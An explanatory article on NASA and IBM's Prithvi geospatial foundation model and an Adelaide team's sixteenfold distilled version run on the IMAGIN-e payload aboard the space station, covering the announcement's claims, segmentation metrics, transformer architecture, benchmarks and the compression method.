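# Prithvi in Orbit: Running NASA and IBM's Geospatial Foundation Model in Space

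## What was announced, what was done, and the ideas needed to follow it

Prithvi is an artificial intelligence model that analyses satellite images of the Earth's land surface. NASA and IBM built it and released it as open source, and researchers adapt it to tasks such as mapping floods, finding burn scars and predicting crop yields. By late 2025, a team led from Adelaide, in South Australia, had made a version about one-sixteenth the size of the original and run it on a computer mounted outside the International Space Station. There it marked clouds and flood water in test images the team had sent up with it. A power fault had disabled the main camera beside the computer, so the model processed no new images.

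NASA announced the work in May 2026 under a headline that called Prithvi the first AI geospatial foundation model in orbit. A geospatial foundation model is a general model of Earth images that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The announcement named two orbiting platforms, IMAGIN-e (equipment on the space station) and Kanyini (a small satellite of the South Australian government). According to the team's preprint, however, the model ran in orbit only on the space station, and the Kanyini tests took place on the ground, on a working copy of the satellite's instrument. IBM Research's early 2026 article *AI for seeing the forest — and the trees* also mentions a run on the space station but none on Kanyini. Ten months before NASA's announcement, Kanyini's managers had reported in SmartSat CRC's *Kanyini Mission Update* (2025) that they had lost contact with the satellite's camera.

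The word "first" is also open to dispute, because a seminar notice from ESA Φ-lab (2025) describes another such model, TerraMind, as deployed on a project called AI-eXpress.

Much of the rest of NASA's text was about what might come next. Kevin Murphy, the agency's chief science data officer, cited the result as a reason to release models openly. Andrew Du, who led the project in Adelaide, suggested that operators might one day ask a satellite questions in ordinary language and get a conversational reply. That would require a language model, whereas Prithvi takes in images and outputs a map or a label. NASA also listed plans for more open models in planetary science, astrophysics, and the biological and physical sciences, following Surya, a model of the Sun it released in 2025.

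### The dates

The run took place at least five months before the announcement, which makes it look like an event of spring 2026. The team's preprint, posted on 1 December 2025, describes the run as finished. The computer had been in place outside the station since August 2024, and the team compressed Prithvi-EO-2.0, a version of Prithvi that dates from December 2024. The run therefore almost certainly fell within the twelve months before the preprint. Neither NASA nor IBM Research gave an exact date.

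| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | IMAGIN-e leaves for the space station on a SpaceX cargo flight |
| August 2024 | IMAGIN-e takes its place on Bartolomeo, a platform outside the station; Kanyini launches on the 17th |
| December 2024 | The paper on Prithvi-EO-2.0 appears |
| 8 July 2025 | SmartSat CRC reports the loss of contact with Kanyini's camera |
| Between December 2024 and November 2025 | The compressed model runs on IMAGIN-e |
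| 1 December 2025 | The team posts its preprint |
| 7 May 2026 | Date on NASA's announcement |

In June 2026 a revised version of NASA's text, which the trade magazine Coordinates reprinted in its *GIS News* (2026), pointed readers to the paper and still called it a preprint. The revision also kept the statement about two orbiting platforms.

### Who took part

NASA and IBM supplied the model, and NASA credits the orbital work to others. NASA's IMPACT group, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, built the model with IBM Research. NASA also names the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, whose machine the partners used to develop Prithvi.

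Du is a postdoctoral researcher at Adelaide University and an AI engineer at SmartSat CRC. The university opened in 2026 through a merger of the University of Adelaide and the University of South Australia, so papers and articles give different university names for the same people. One of Du's co-authors, the computer scientist Tat-Jun Chin, leads the university's AI for Space Group, according to the Australian Space Forum's *Tat-Jun Chin*.

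SmartSat CRC is a Cooperative Research Centre, an Australian research partnership between universities, companies and government. It led the Kanyini mission, according to *Kanyini Mission* by the South Australian Space Industry Centre (SASIC), a state body. The Adelaide firm Inovor built the satellite. A successor to SmartSat, the Australasian Space Innovation Institute, was due to start work in January 2026, according to Lab Online's *Australasian Space Innovation Institute launched*.

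NASA's original text credited only the two Australian institutions, and the revised text added two European partners. The first is Φ-lab, the European Space Agency's group for new technology in Earth observation. The agency had already put AI into orbit with its Φsat satellites. The second is Thales Alenia Space, a European satellite manufacturer, which developed IMAGIN-e with Microsoft and tested the compressed model on a ground copy of the payload's computer before the run in orbit. The payload is meant for trials of this kind. Thales Alenia Space said in *IMAGIN-e payload unlocks the potential of Space Edge Computing aboard the ISS* (2026) that the payload had worked for more than a year and had run applications from outside partners as well as the company's own.

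### Why analyse images in orbit

A satellite normally stores its images until it passes over a ground station, then transmits them. Computers on the ground turn them into useful information. Girard (2025), of the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, put the typical wait for satellite data at 24 hours, because the satellite has to fly over a station and the computing centres have a heavy workload. NASA's Earth-observing satellites alone send down terabytes of images a day, according to IBM Research.

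Kanyini's camera records 50 narrow bands of colour, where an ordinary camera records three. One scene, called a data cube because the bands stack like sheets of paper, holds about 4.4 million pixels. If each pixel takes 16 bits per band, a scene is roughly 440 megabytes before compression. A map that marks each pixel as "water" or "not water" needs only one bit per pixel, or about half a megabyte, which is 800 times smaller than the uncompressed scene.

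Onboard analysis can exploit that difference in two ways. The satellite can send down the answer first and the images later, or not at all. It can also discard images nobody will want, mainly those where cloud hides the ground, to keep the radio link free for the rest.

Speed matters most for events that move, such as fires. With processing in orbit, Du told IBM Research, people could follow a fire's path "in minutes instead of hours". SASIC has described a planned Kanyini project, led by the University of South Australia, that would detect fires 500 times faster than processing on the ground. Both statements are hopes rather than measurements. Onboard analysis removes the queue at the computing centre and most of the transmission time, but a finished flood map may still have to wait for a radio link to a ground station.

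### Why onboard models have been small

Neural networks have run on satellites for some years. ESA Φ-lab describes one payload, launched in January 2022 on a spacecraft from the company D-Orbit, that let operators upload new machine-learning models after launch. But four shortages have kept such models mostly small and limited each to one job.

Power and memory are the obvious constraints on running a model in orbit. A small satellite has a few watts to spare for computing, and Kanyini's onboard computer has 2 gigabytes of working memory for everything it does. The main part of the original Prithvi would fill more than half of that memory before any image was loaded.

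Labelled data is also scarce. Training a network to find water has traditionally required many images in which somebody has already marked the water. A new camera has none before launch, and labels made for another camera fit it imperfectly because the colours, resolution and noise differ.

The last shortage is uplink, the radio capacity from the ground to the spacecraft. NASA notes that satellites in service often cannot accept large software updates, which pushes engineers towards light, specialised models. But if a satellite carries a cloud detector and its owners later want flood maps, they must collect flood data, train a second network and send up the whole of it. They must repeat this process for each further task.

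### Foundation models, encoders and task heads

Developers first train a foundation model on a very large body of unlabelled data, which is plentiful because nobody has to label it. The model learns a general way of describing its input, and users then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. Large language models are foundation models trained on text, while Prithvi was trained on more than a decade of images from the American Landsat and European Sentinel-2 satellites.

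Once adapted, such a model has two parts: a large encoder shared between tasks, and a small network for each task, called a task head (NASA calls it a "decoder package"). The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers that describe its textures, edges, balance of colours and how one area relates to its neighbours. These lists are meaningless to a person and do not yet identify floods or clouds. A task head turns them into one product, such as a flood map or a yes-or-no answer on cloud. The Adelaide team kept the encoder fixed while training its heads, so several heads can share one encoder, and a new task only requires sending up a new head from the ground. This makes foundation models attractive for satellites despite their size.

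The encoder processes a scene as tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, which software first cuts from the data cube. One scene from Kanyini makes 88 tiles. Each pixel covers 75 metres of ground, so a tile is about 17 kilometres across. The heads can classify a tile, which gives it a single label such as "cloudy", or segment it, which labels every pixel to produce a map.

According to NASA, the team chose Prithvi because it performed well across many Earth observation tasks and because anyone could download it. Its availability mattered because training a foundation model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing. Du said he would have had to train his own if Prithvi had been closed.

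### How to score a map

To judge a segmentation, researchers compare the model's map with a reference map, which they call the ground truth. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and water covers 10 of them. The model marks 12 pixels as water, and 8 of those really are water. That gives four counts:

- 8 true positives (TP): water that the model marked as water
- 4 false positives (FP): dry land that the model marked as water
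- 2 false negatives (FN): water that the model missed
- 86 true negatives (TN): dry land that the model left alone

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, which is 94% here. Accuracy overstates how well the model finds water, because most of the image is dry and a model that marked no water anywhere would still score 90%.

Intersection over union, or IoU, avoids this by ignoring the true negatives. It divides the area where the two maps agree on water by the area that either of them marks as water:

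$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{8}{8+4+2} \approx 0.57$$

The blank map would have an IoU of zero for water. The IoU for dry land here is 86/92, or 0.93. The average over the classes is the mean IoU (mIoU), here 0.75. The mIoU can therefore be good even when the result for the rarer class is poor, so the IoU for water is more informative for floods.

F1 combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of marked pixels that really are water (8 of 12), and recall is the share of real water that the model found (8 of 10). F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

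$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{16}{22} \approx 0.73$$

For a single class, F1 and IoU are both calculated from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and they always rank two maps in the same order. F1 is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1, so an F1 score from one study cannot be compared directly with an IoU score from another.

The false-positive rate is the share of true negatives and false positives together that the model got wrong:

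$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{4}{90} \approx 4.4\%$$

False positives matter most in cloud detection, where "positive" means cloudy and the model may classify a whole tile at once. If the satellite deletes cloudy tiles to save downlink capacity, each false positive means a clear image is lost for good. In flood mapping, false negatives matter more because they can leave a flooded village off the map, while a false positive only means that someone has to take a second look.

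## Prithvi: its training data, architecture and results on the ground

The Adelaide team started from Prithvi-EO-2.0-300M, a version of Prithvi with about 300 million weights, the numbers a network learns in training. NASA, IBM and their partners had trained it on a single dataset, NASA's Harmonized Landsat and Sentinel-2 (HLS), which merges images from those two families of satellites.

### The training images

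The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 record the ground in pixels 30 metres across, and each returns to the same place every 16 days. Europe's Sentinel-2A and 2B record finer pixels, mostly 10 to 20 metres across, and together they return every five days. NASA combines data from both pairs to get an image of the same land every two to three days at 30 metres. NASA's *Harmonized Landsat and Sentinel-2 Product* (2026) gives an interval of 1.6 days with a third Sentinel-2 satellite included.

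The original images do not match because the cameras divide the spectrum slightly differently, view the ground from different angles and have pixels of different sizes. To harmonise the images, NASA removes the effect of the atmosphere, so that each pixel gives the share of sunlight that the ground reflects. It then adjusts for colour bands and viewing angle, and resamples everything to a common grid of 30-metre pixels. A separate layer marks clouds and their shadows. Afterwards, a field should have nearly the same values in a Landsat image as in a Sentinel-2 image from the same day.

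HLS has fifteen bands, but some come from only one of the two families. Prithvi uses six that both record: blue, green, red, near infrared and two shortwave infrared bands. The infrared bands carry much of the useful information, because healthy leaves reflect near infrared strongly, water absorbs almost all of it, and burnt ground stands out in shortwave infrared. The version that ran in orbit uses only the first four, because the cameras on Kanyini and IMAGIN-e do not record shortwave infrared.

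The archive is too large and repetitive to train on whole, so *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues, 2024) used a sample. HLS divides the land into about 18,000 squares, each 110 kilometres wide. The developers chose 3,028 of these from a range of land cover types and ecological regions, with extra weight on cities and mixed landscapes. From each square they took sequences of four images of the same place, one to six months apart, and cut them into pieces of 256 by 256 pixels. They discarded any piece with more than 1% missing pixels or more than 20% cloud cover. That left 4.2 million training samples of four pieces each, or nearly 17 million pieces, each covering a square 7.7 kilometres wide. Prithvi therefore learned mostly from clear skies, although cloud detection was one of the two tasks it later performed in orbit.

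Prithvi's training images date from 2014 to 2023, which is ten calendar years, although NASA's announcement described the model as trained on "13 years' worth of data". According to NASA's *Harmonized Landsat/Sentinel-2 Imagery* (2022), the Landsat part of the archive begins in April 2013 and the Sentinel-2 part in December 2015. The Landsat start date is thirteen years before the announcement, so NASA probably counted the years the archive covers rather than the years the developers sampled.

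### One tile in the encoder

Prithvi's encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words in a sentence. The team's preprint, *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (Du, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025), describes the steps.

Take a single tile of 224 by 224 pixels with six bands. Software cuts it into 14 rows of 14 patches, which makes 196. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, or 480 metres on the ground, and contains 16 × 16 × 6 = 1,536 brightness values. The encoder turns these into 1,024 new numbers, the patch's embedding, by multiplying them by a table of learned weights:

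$$z_i = E\,x_i + b + p_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of 1,536 values in patch $i$, $E$ is the table of weights, $b$ is a learned constant for each of the 1,024 outputs, and $p_i$ is a code for the patch's position. The encoder needs the position code because the later layers would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered pile. The code is a fixed pattern of waves:

$$PE_{pos,2i} = \sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/D}}\right), \qquad PE_{pos,2i+1} = \cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/D}}\right)$$

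In this formula, $pos$ is the position, $D$ is the length of the code, and $i$ now counts the code's pairs of numbers. The fast waves (small $i$) distinguish neighbouring patches, and the slow ones distinguish distant patches. Prithvi computes a separate code for the row, the column and the date, and combines them.

The encoder also adds a class token, a 197th list of 1,024 numbers that doesn't correspond to any patch. As the layers mix information between the lists, the class token becomes a summary of the whole tile.

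### Attention

A dark patch might be water, the shadow of a hill or burnt ground, and its surroundings often show which it is. The attention operation adds information about each patch's surroundings to its list of numbers.

From every list, an attention layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To find how relevant patch B is to patch A, the layer multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means high relevance. The layer scales these scores, converts them into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of the values:

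$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and $d$ is the length of each key. Suppose there were only three patches, with scaled scores for patch A of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises $e$ (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total. The shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first patch contributes about two-thirds of the new information in A's list. The shares depend on the image and on the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, which are learned in training rather than programmed by hand.

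A real tile has 197 lists, so each of the layer's 16 parallel "heads" computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 scores. Each head has its own queries and keys, which lets one layer capture several kinds of relation. The layer then joins the heads' outputs back into lists of 1,024 numbers, and a small two-layer network processes each list separately. The attention step and the small network each add their result to their input, so earlier information carries through.

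Attention and the small network together form one block, and the encoder stacks 24 of them. With an embedding dimension of $D$, each block has about $12D^2$ weights, with $4D^2$ in the attention layer and $8D^2$ in the small network. For $D$ = 1,024, that is about 12.6 million weights per block and 302 million in all, which accounts for the model's size.

The output has the same shape as the input, 197 lists of 1,024 numbers, but each list now also reflects the rest of the tile. A task head uses the class token to label a whole tile, or puts the other 196 lists back into their 14 by 14 grid to draw a map.

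### Training by filling in gaps

The developers trained these weights without labels, as a masked autoencoder. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Software takes a sample, trims it to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches. Four dates make 784 patches.
2. It hides a random part of them. Du and colleagues hid 75% when they trained their smaller versions, which leaves 49 visible patches in a tile with one date.
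3. The encoder processes only the visible patches, which saves a great deal of computing.
4. A second network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output and a placeholder for each hidden patch, all with their position codes. It predicts the missing pixel values.
5. Software compares the prediction with the real image and changes the weights of both networks slightly to reduce the error.

The error, or loss, is the mean squared difference over the hidden patches:

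$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat{x}_{ij}-x_{ij}\right)^2$$

$M$ is the set of hidden patches, $n$ is the number of values in a patch (1,536), $x_{ij}$ is a true value and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the predicted one. Users need this decoder only for training and then replace it with a task head, so it is not one of NASA's "decoder packages".

The original image supplies the right answers. To fill a gap in the middle of a river, the network has to represent where the river runs on either side. With images from four dates, it can also use the same field in another month, if it has learned how crops change with the seasons. But the loss measures only how closely the predicted pixels match the originals. A network could fill gaps well and still produce embeddings that work poorly for flood mapping, so developers also have to test it on labelled tasks.

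*Foundation Models for Generalist Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Roy et al., 2023) describes how well the first Prithvi reconstructed partly hidden images of places it had not trained on. The model filled in the missing parts very accurately when half of an image was hidden, but when 90% was hidden, it was accurate only near the visible pixels.

Training the 300-million-parameter model took roughly eleven days on 80 high-end GPUs of the JUWELS supercomputer at Jülich, or about 21,000 GPU-hours. Szwarcman and colleagues needed only one such GPU each time they adapted the model to a particular task.

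### From the United States to the whole world

NASA and IBM released the first Prithvi in August 2023. Jakubik and colleagues trained it on about a terabyte of HLS images of the contiguous United States, all from the Landsat part of the dataset. *Geospatial foundation models for image analysis* (2024), a separate study of the model, dates those images to 2017. The second generation followed in December 2024.

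| Version | Weights | Training samples | Area | Dates per sample | Patch width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-1.0 (2023) | 100 million | 250,000 | Contiguous US | 3 | 16 pixels |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0-300M (2024) | 300 million | 4.2 million | Global | 4 | 16 pixels |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0-600M (2024) | 600 million | 4.2 million | Global | 4 | 14 pixels |

Each 2024 model also has a variant with "TL" in its name, for time and location. This variant takes in the date of each image and the latitude and longitude of its centre. During training, the developers sometimes withheld this information at random so that the model would also work without it.

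### Results at release

Szwarcman and colleagues tested the new models on GEO-Bench, a collection of twelve public datasets, six for classification and six for segmentation. The images range from drone photographs with 10-centimetre pixels to Landsat scenes. For each model and dataset, they tried ten training settings, then repeated the training ten times with the best one. They tested the first Prithvi and six other geospatial foundation models the same way.

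The Prithvi-EO-2.0 paper reports a gain of 8% over the first Prithvi, which is a relative gain for the largest model, 600M-TL. The twelve scores in the paper's appendix average 69.9 for the first Prithvi and 75.6 for 600M-TL. The plain 300M model, which later went to Adelaide, averages 73.5, a gain of 5%. The paper's claim to have beaten all six rival models is true only of the 600M models. Four of the six scored higher than the plain 300M model, and the best of them, DeCUR, averaged 74.7 with only 25 million weights.

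Part of the improvement came from the data. When the developers trained a model of the old size on the new global images, it scored 3% better than the first Prithvi. The rest came with the larger networks and, in the TL variants, the added dates and locations.

Results on one dataset, a map of cashew plantations in seven classes, are somewhat suspect because its test images contain only six of the classes. If a model marks even one pixel as the absent class, that class enters the average with a score of zero and lowers the average by a seventh. Scores on this dataset varied by more than ten points between repeated runs of the same model. Without it, the 8% gain falls to 7%.

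The developers also worked with specialists on practical tasks. For floods, they used Sen1Floods11, a set of 446 labelled images from 11 flood events. The IoU for water rose from 79.6% with the first Prithvi to 82.2% with the 300M model and 83.1% with the 600M-TL model. For burn scars, the same three models scored 76.8%, 79.9% and 83.2%.

Prithvi's advantage was larger when labels were scarce. On the landslide task, the 300M model beat U-Net, a standard segmentation network, by 0.9 points of mIoU with all 3,799 training images and by 4.8 points with 50.

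Prithvi did poorly on some tasks. When grading burns by severity, it scored an mIoU of only 31%. The developers suspected that its large patches were one reason, since severe burns often appear as small spots within milder ones. When estimating the biomass of Finnish forests, the 300M model had an error about a fifth larger than that of the winning entry in an earlier competition. That entry also used radar, which penetrates the canopy, while Prithvi did best on this task with optical images alone.

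### Prithvi among newer models

*Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026), a paper on flood mapping, calls Prithvi one of the most widely used models of its kind. But wide use is weak evidence of accuracy, and some comparisons with other models are already out of date when published. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which introduced a mapping model from Google DeepMind, compared that model with Prithvi 1.0 more than half a year after version 2.0 came out.

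*GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide. It ranks 14 models on 19 datasets, with every weight of each model retrained for each task. The models include Clay, an open geospatial model with small patches; TerraMind, which is also claimed to have reached orbit; and ConvNeXt, a network trained on everyday photographs. In the table, "Core" is a balanced selection of the datasets, and the multispectral group consists of tasks on which models do worse when given only red, green and blue.

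| Model | Weights | Rank, core | Rank, multispectral | Rank, several dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay v1 | 86 million | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 390 million | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0-600M-TL | 600 million | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| TerraMind v1 Large | 300 million | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0-300M-TL | 300 million | 9 | 9 | 5 |

A year after its release, the larger Prithvi still ranked near the top where infrared bands mattered, while the smaller one ranked in the lower half. People from IBM and NASA who had worked on Prithvi co-authored the benchmark, so the model's middling rank is unlikely to be due to hostility toward it.

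These ranks are only a rough guide to how the models would compare on a satellite. The Adelaide team kept its encoder fixed, and Simumba and colleagues found that fixing the encoder lowered scores and changed which model ranked higher in more than 20% of pairs.

Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested fixed encoders in *geo-eval-harness*. For classification, they trained only a single simple layer on top of each encoder and gave each model all the bands it could use. The 300M Prithvi averaged 73.5 across four datasets, which matches its GEO-Bench average only by coincidence. Its mean rank was 27.8 among 85 models. Of the models they listed, OlmoEarth v1.3, a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored highest at 78.4. TerraMind Large scored 77.6, and ResNet-50, an older network trained on ordinary photographs, scored 67.9.

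On a fifth dataset, which covers tree species, Prithvi scored 60.6, below the 64.2 scored by image filters with random, untrained weights. The same filters also beat Clay, so the dataset may be a poor test of what an encoder has learned when only one simple layer is added on top.

Small gaps in such tables deserve little weight. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers that found 47 cases where published scores for the same model, benchmark and protocol differed by at least five points. In their own runs, changing how the software scaled the input pixels moved some scores by up to 37.5 points. Three of Prithvi's developers were among those who reviewed how the new tests ran their models, so a simple set-up mistake is less likely to explain why Prithvi scored five points below OlmoEarth.

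## How the model was made sixteen times smaller

The encoder of the 300M Prithvi has 303.36 million weights and takes up 1,157 megabytes. Du and colleagues shrank it by reducing one main setting, the embedding dimension, from 1,024 to 256. The smaller encoder represents each image patch with 256 numbers and has 19.22 million weights, which take up 73.3 megabytes. They also built an intermediate version with an embedding dimension of 512.

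The small encoder could not copy the large one's weights because its weight matrices have different dimensions. The team had to train it from scratch, using the large model as its teacher.

### The arithmetic

Most of the weights are in matrices that convert one list of $D$ numbers into another, where $D$ is the embedding dimension. Each matrix has $D$ rows and $D$ columns, so reducing $D$ to a quarter of its original value reduces the matrix to a sixteenth of its original size.

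Each block of the encoder contains the equivalent of twelve such tables, four in the attention layer and eight in the small network that follows it. Szwarcman and colleagues based the 300M model on ViT-L, a standard design for a large vision transformer. Its TL variant has 24 blocks, according to the settings IBM and NASA published.

| Embedding dimension | Weights per block ($12D^2$) | Weights in 24 blocks | Other weights | Total | File size |
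|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12.58 million | 301.99 million | 1.37 million | 303.36 million | 1,157 MB |
| 512 | 3.15 million | 75.50 million | 0.69 million | 76.18 million | 291 MB |
| 256 | 0.79 million | 18.87 million | 0.34 million | 19.22 million | 73.3 MB |

The "other weights" grow in proportion to $D$ rather than $D^2$. For an encoder that takes four colour bands, the full count is

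$$W(D) = 288D^2 + 1{,}340D$$

The 288 is 24 blocks times 12. The encoder's first step accounts for 1,024 of the 1,340, because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in four bands has 1,024 brightness values, and each needs a weight for each of the $D$ outputs. The other 316 cover the class token and small constants. This formula gives the preprint's totals for all three sizes. Since the second term shrinks only fourfold, the whole encoder became 15.8 times smaller, which the team rounds to 16.

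The computation per tile fell by a factor of 14.5, from about 62 billion multiplications in the large encoder to 4.2 billion in the small one. It fell by less than sixteen because attention compares every patch with every other patch, and the number of patches did not change. Each comparison takes a quarter as many multiplications as before, while most of the other work takes a sixteenth as many.

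### Why the team cut only the width

Du and colleagues considered four other ways to shrink the encoder and gave a reason for rejecting each. Their experiments varied only the embedding dimension and the training method, so they did not test these reasons.

The team kept all 24 blocks because they thought a shallower network can represent less and may make distillation unstable. Reducing the width also shrinks the model faster, since halving $D$ leaves a quarter of the model and removing half the blocks leaves half. But the team could have reduced both. Twelve blocks with an embedding dimension of about 360 would have roughly as many weights as compact Prithvi. Experience with language models suggests that this can work. DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face released in 2019, has half as many layers as its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's performance on a standard set of language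 tests.

The number of attention heads doesn't affect the model's size, because the same $D$ numbers are split among however many heads there are. The team kept 16 heads, so each one has 16 numbers per patch, down from 64 in the original. Du and colleagues argue that fewer heads would capture less varied patterns. That may be true, but each head now compares patches using much less information. Standard small vision transformers usually keep 64 numbers per head, which here would mean four heads. Models may also have more heads than they need. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed many heads from trained language models with little loss of accuracy.

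The MLP ratio is the factor by which the small network in each block lengthens its lists of numbers. In Prithvi it is four. These networks hold two-thirds of the weights in a block, so lowering the ratio to two would remove a third of the total and bring compact Prithvi down to about 13 million weights. Du and colleagues say that lowering the ratio would save little and might hurt performance. The saving would be small compared with the sixteenfold cut, but larger than their description suggests.

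The paper makes a stronger case against larger patches. Using patches 32 pixels wide would leave only 49 patches per tile and cut the computing to about a quarter, but it would make the file slightly bigger because each patch would have four times as many brightness values to convert. It would also blur the resulting maps. Prithvi's developers suspected that even 16-pixel patches were too coarse for grading burns, and on Kanyini, where a pixel is 75 metres wide, a 16-pixel patch is 1.2 kilometres wide.

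### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The method is best known from classification. The label for a photograph of a rice paddy might be just "cropland", while a good teacher might output 70% cropland, 25% wetland and 5% open water. Unlike the label, the percentages show the student which classes resemble each other.

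Prithvi has no classes to output before somebody adds a task head. It can only reconstruct images, so the team had the student imitate its reconstructions. They call this dual-MAE distillation, because teacher and student are both masked autoencoders, each with its own encoder and decoder. One round of training works as follows:

1. Software takes a tile from the HLS archive, in four colour bands, and cuts it into 196 patches.
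2. The teacher's encoder processes all 196 patches, and its decoder reconstructs the whole tile.
3. Software hides 147 patches, or 75%, chosen at random. The student's encoder processes only the other 49.
4. The student's decoder reconstructs the whole tile from the results.
5. Software compares the two reconstructions at the 147 hidden positions and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

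The loss is the mean squared difference at the hidden positions:

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_{ij}-t_{ij}\right)^2$$

This is the loss from ordinary masked training, except that the teacher's value $t_{ij}$ replaces the true pixel $x_{ij}$. The student's value is $s_{ij}$, and $n$ is now 1,024 because there are only four bands. After training, the team discarded both decoders and kept the student's encoder.

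It may seem odd to train on a copy when the original image is available. One possible benefit is that the copy contains less noise. Satellite images include a good deal of detail that nobody could predict from the surrounding patches, such as sensor noise or a single bright roof. Suppose the teacher's reconstruction leaves this detail out, so that $x = t + e$, where $e$ is the missing detail. If $e$ averages zero and has no connection with either model's output, the expected error against the real image splits into two parts:

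$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-x)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(s-t)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[e^2\right]$$

Training can't reduce the second part. It doesn't change which student is best, but it adds random variation to every training step. A student trained on $t$ avoids that variation and may learn faster from the same images. "Prithvi in Orbit" gives only the general explanation that the teacher guides the student towards effective representations.

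The teacher's copies may not have been so clean. Prithvi's original training measured errors only at hidden patches, so it never corrected the model's output for visible ones. During distillation the teacher received the complete tile, so every patch it reconstructed was visible. Du and colleagues do not report how closely these reconstructions matched the real images. They also trained models of both sizes without a teacher, and concluded from the comparison that distillation made the compressed models more robust. That is a good reason to use distillation, though why it helped is still unclear.

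Another limitation is that the loss applies to reconstructed pixels, while the task heads use the encoder's embeddings. The student could achieve a low loss with embeddings very different from the teacher's, as long as its decoder produced similar images. Feature distillation addresses this by training the student to match the teacher's embeddings directly. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2026) uses this method to build efficient geospatial models.

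Matching features is harder when the two networks have different internal structures, as *Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters* (2026) points out. Dual-MAE distillation compares only finished reconstructions, so it avoids this difficulty and would, in principle, also have worked with a student of a different depth.

The Adelaide team distilled Prithvi before adding any task, so the compact model remains a general encoder and a new task needs only a new head. The surface-water paper's main student, a compact network called EfficientViT-B0, instead learns from a geospatial foundation model to map only water. InstaGeo, another system that paper describes, adapts a foundation model to a task and then distils the result into a smaller version of the same design. Both approaches need another round of distillation for a second task.

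Du and colleagues do not state how many images they used for distillation or how much computing it took. They plan to release their code after the paper's formal publication.

### Four bands instead of six

Compact Prithvi keeps the original's red, green, blue and near infrared bands but drops its two shortwave infrared bands, which neither mission's camera records. Kanyini's main sensor covers wavelengths from 0.45 to 0.95 micrometres, while Prithvi's shortwave bands lie at about 1.6 and 2.2. Dropping them saved almost no space because they would have added only about 131,000 weights, or 0.7%, to the small encoder.

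The missing shortwave infrared bands matter for both tasks the model later performed in orbit. Snow and cloud are both white in visible light and bright in near infrared, but snow is dark in shortwave infrared and most cloud is not. Without those bands, a model has to tell them apart mainly by shape and texture. Muddy flood water can reflect enough visible and near-infrared light to resemble wet soil, but it still absorbs nearly all shortwave infrared.

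IBM Research's *Leading the way in open Earth observation AI* gives a rough idea of how much performance a model can lose without its infrared bands. IBM adapted Prithvi and TerraMind to map crops and burn scars, once with all bands and once with only red, green and blue. Performance fell by up to 25% with only those three bands. Compact Prithvi should lose less on such tasks because it keeps near infrared, which IBM's test also removed.

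The team's comparison between the original and compact models probably doesn't include this loss. The preprint gives the original encoder 303.36 million weights, which matches a four-band version, while a six-band version would have 303.89 million. This suggests that the team reduced the "original" to four bands before measuring it, so both models lacked shortwave infrared. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of the smaller size, and the full six-band Prithvi could be more accurate than the preprint's baseline. Du and colleagues do not explain how they adapted a teacher trained on six bands to work with four.

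### The official small models

In October 2025, about two months before the preprint appeared, IBM and its partners released small models for satellites, phones and laptops. These are separate from compact Prithvi, the Adelaide model. IBM and NASA's official list of releases, *Prithvi for Earth Observation*, includes a "tiny" version and one with 100 million weights, but not the Adelaide model.

| | Compact Prithvi | Official Prithvi tiny |
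|---|---|---|
| Made by | The Adelaide team and its partners | IBM, NASA and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre |
| Weights | 19.2 million | 5 million |
| Embedding dimension | 256 | 192 |
| Colour bands | 4 | 6 |
| Takes in date and location | No | Yes, optionally |
| Training target | The large model's reconstructions | The original images |

The table's width of 192 comes from nthh's *Prithvi-EO-2.0-tiny*, a conversion of the official model that runs in a web browser. If the blocks follow the usual design, each has about 0.44 million weights at that width, so a model with 5 million weights would have roughly a dozen blocks, half as many as the 300M model. IBM and NASA therefore seem to have cut the depth as well as the width, which Du and colleagues had avoided.

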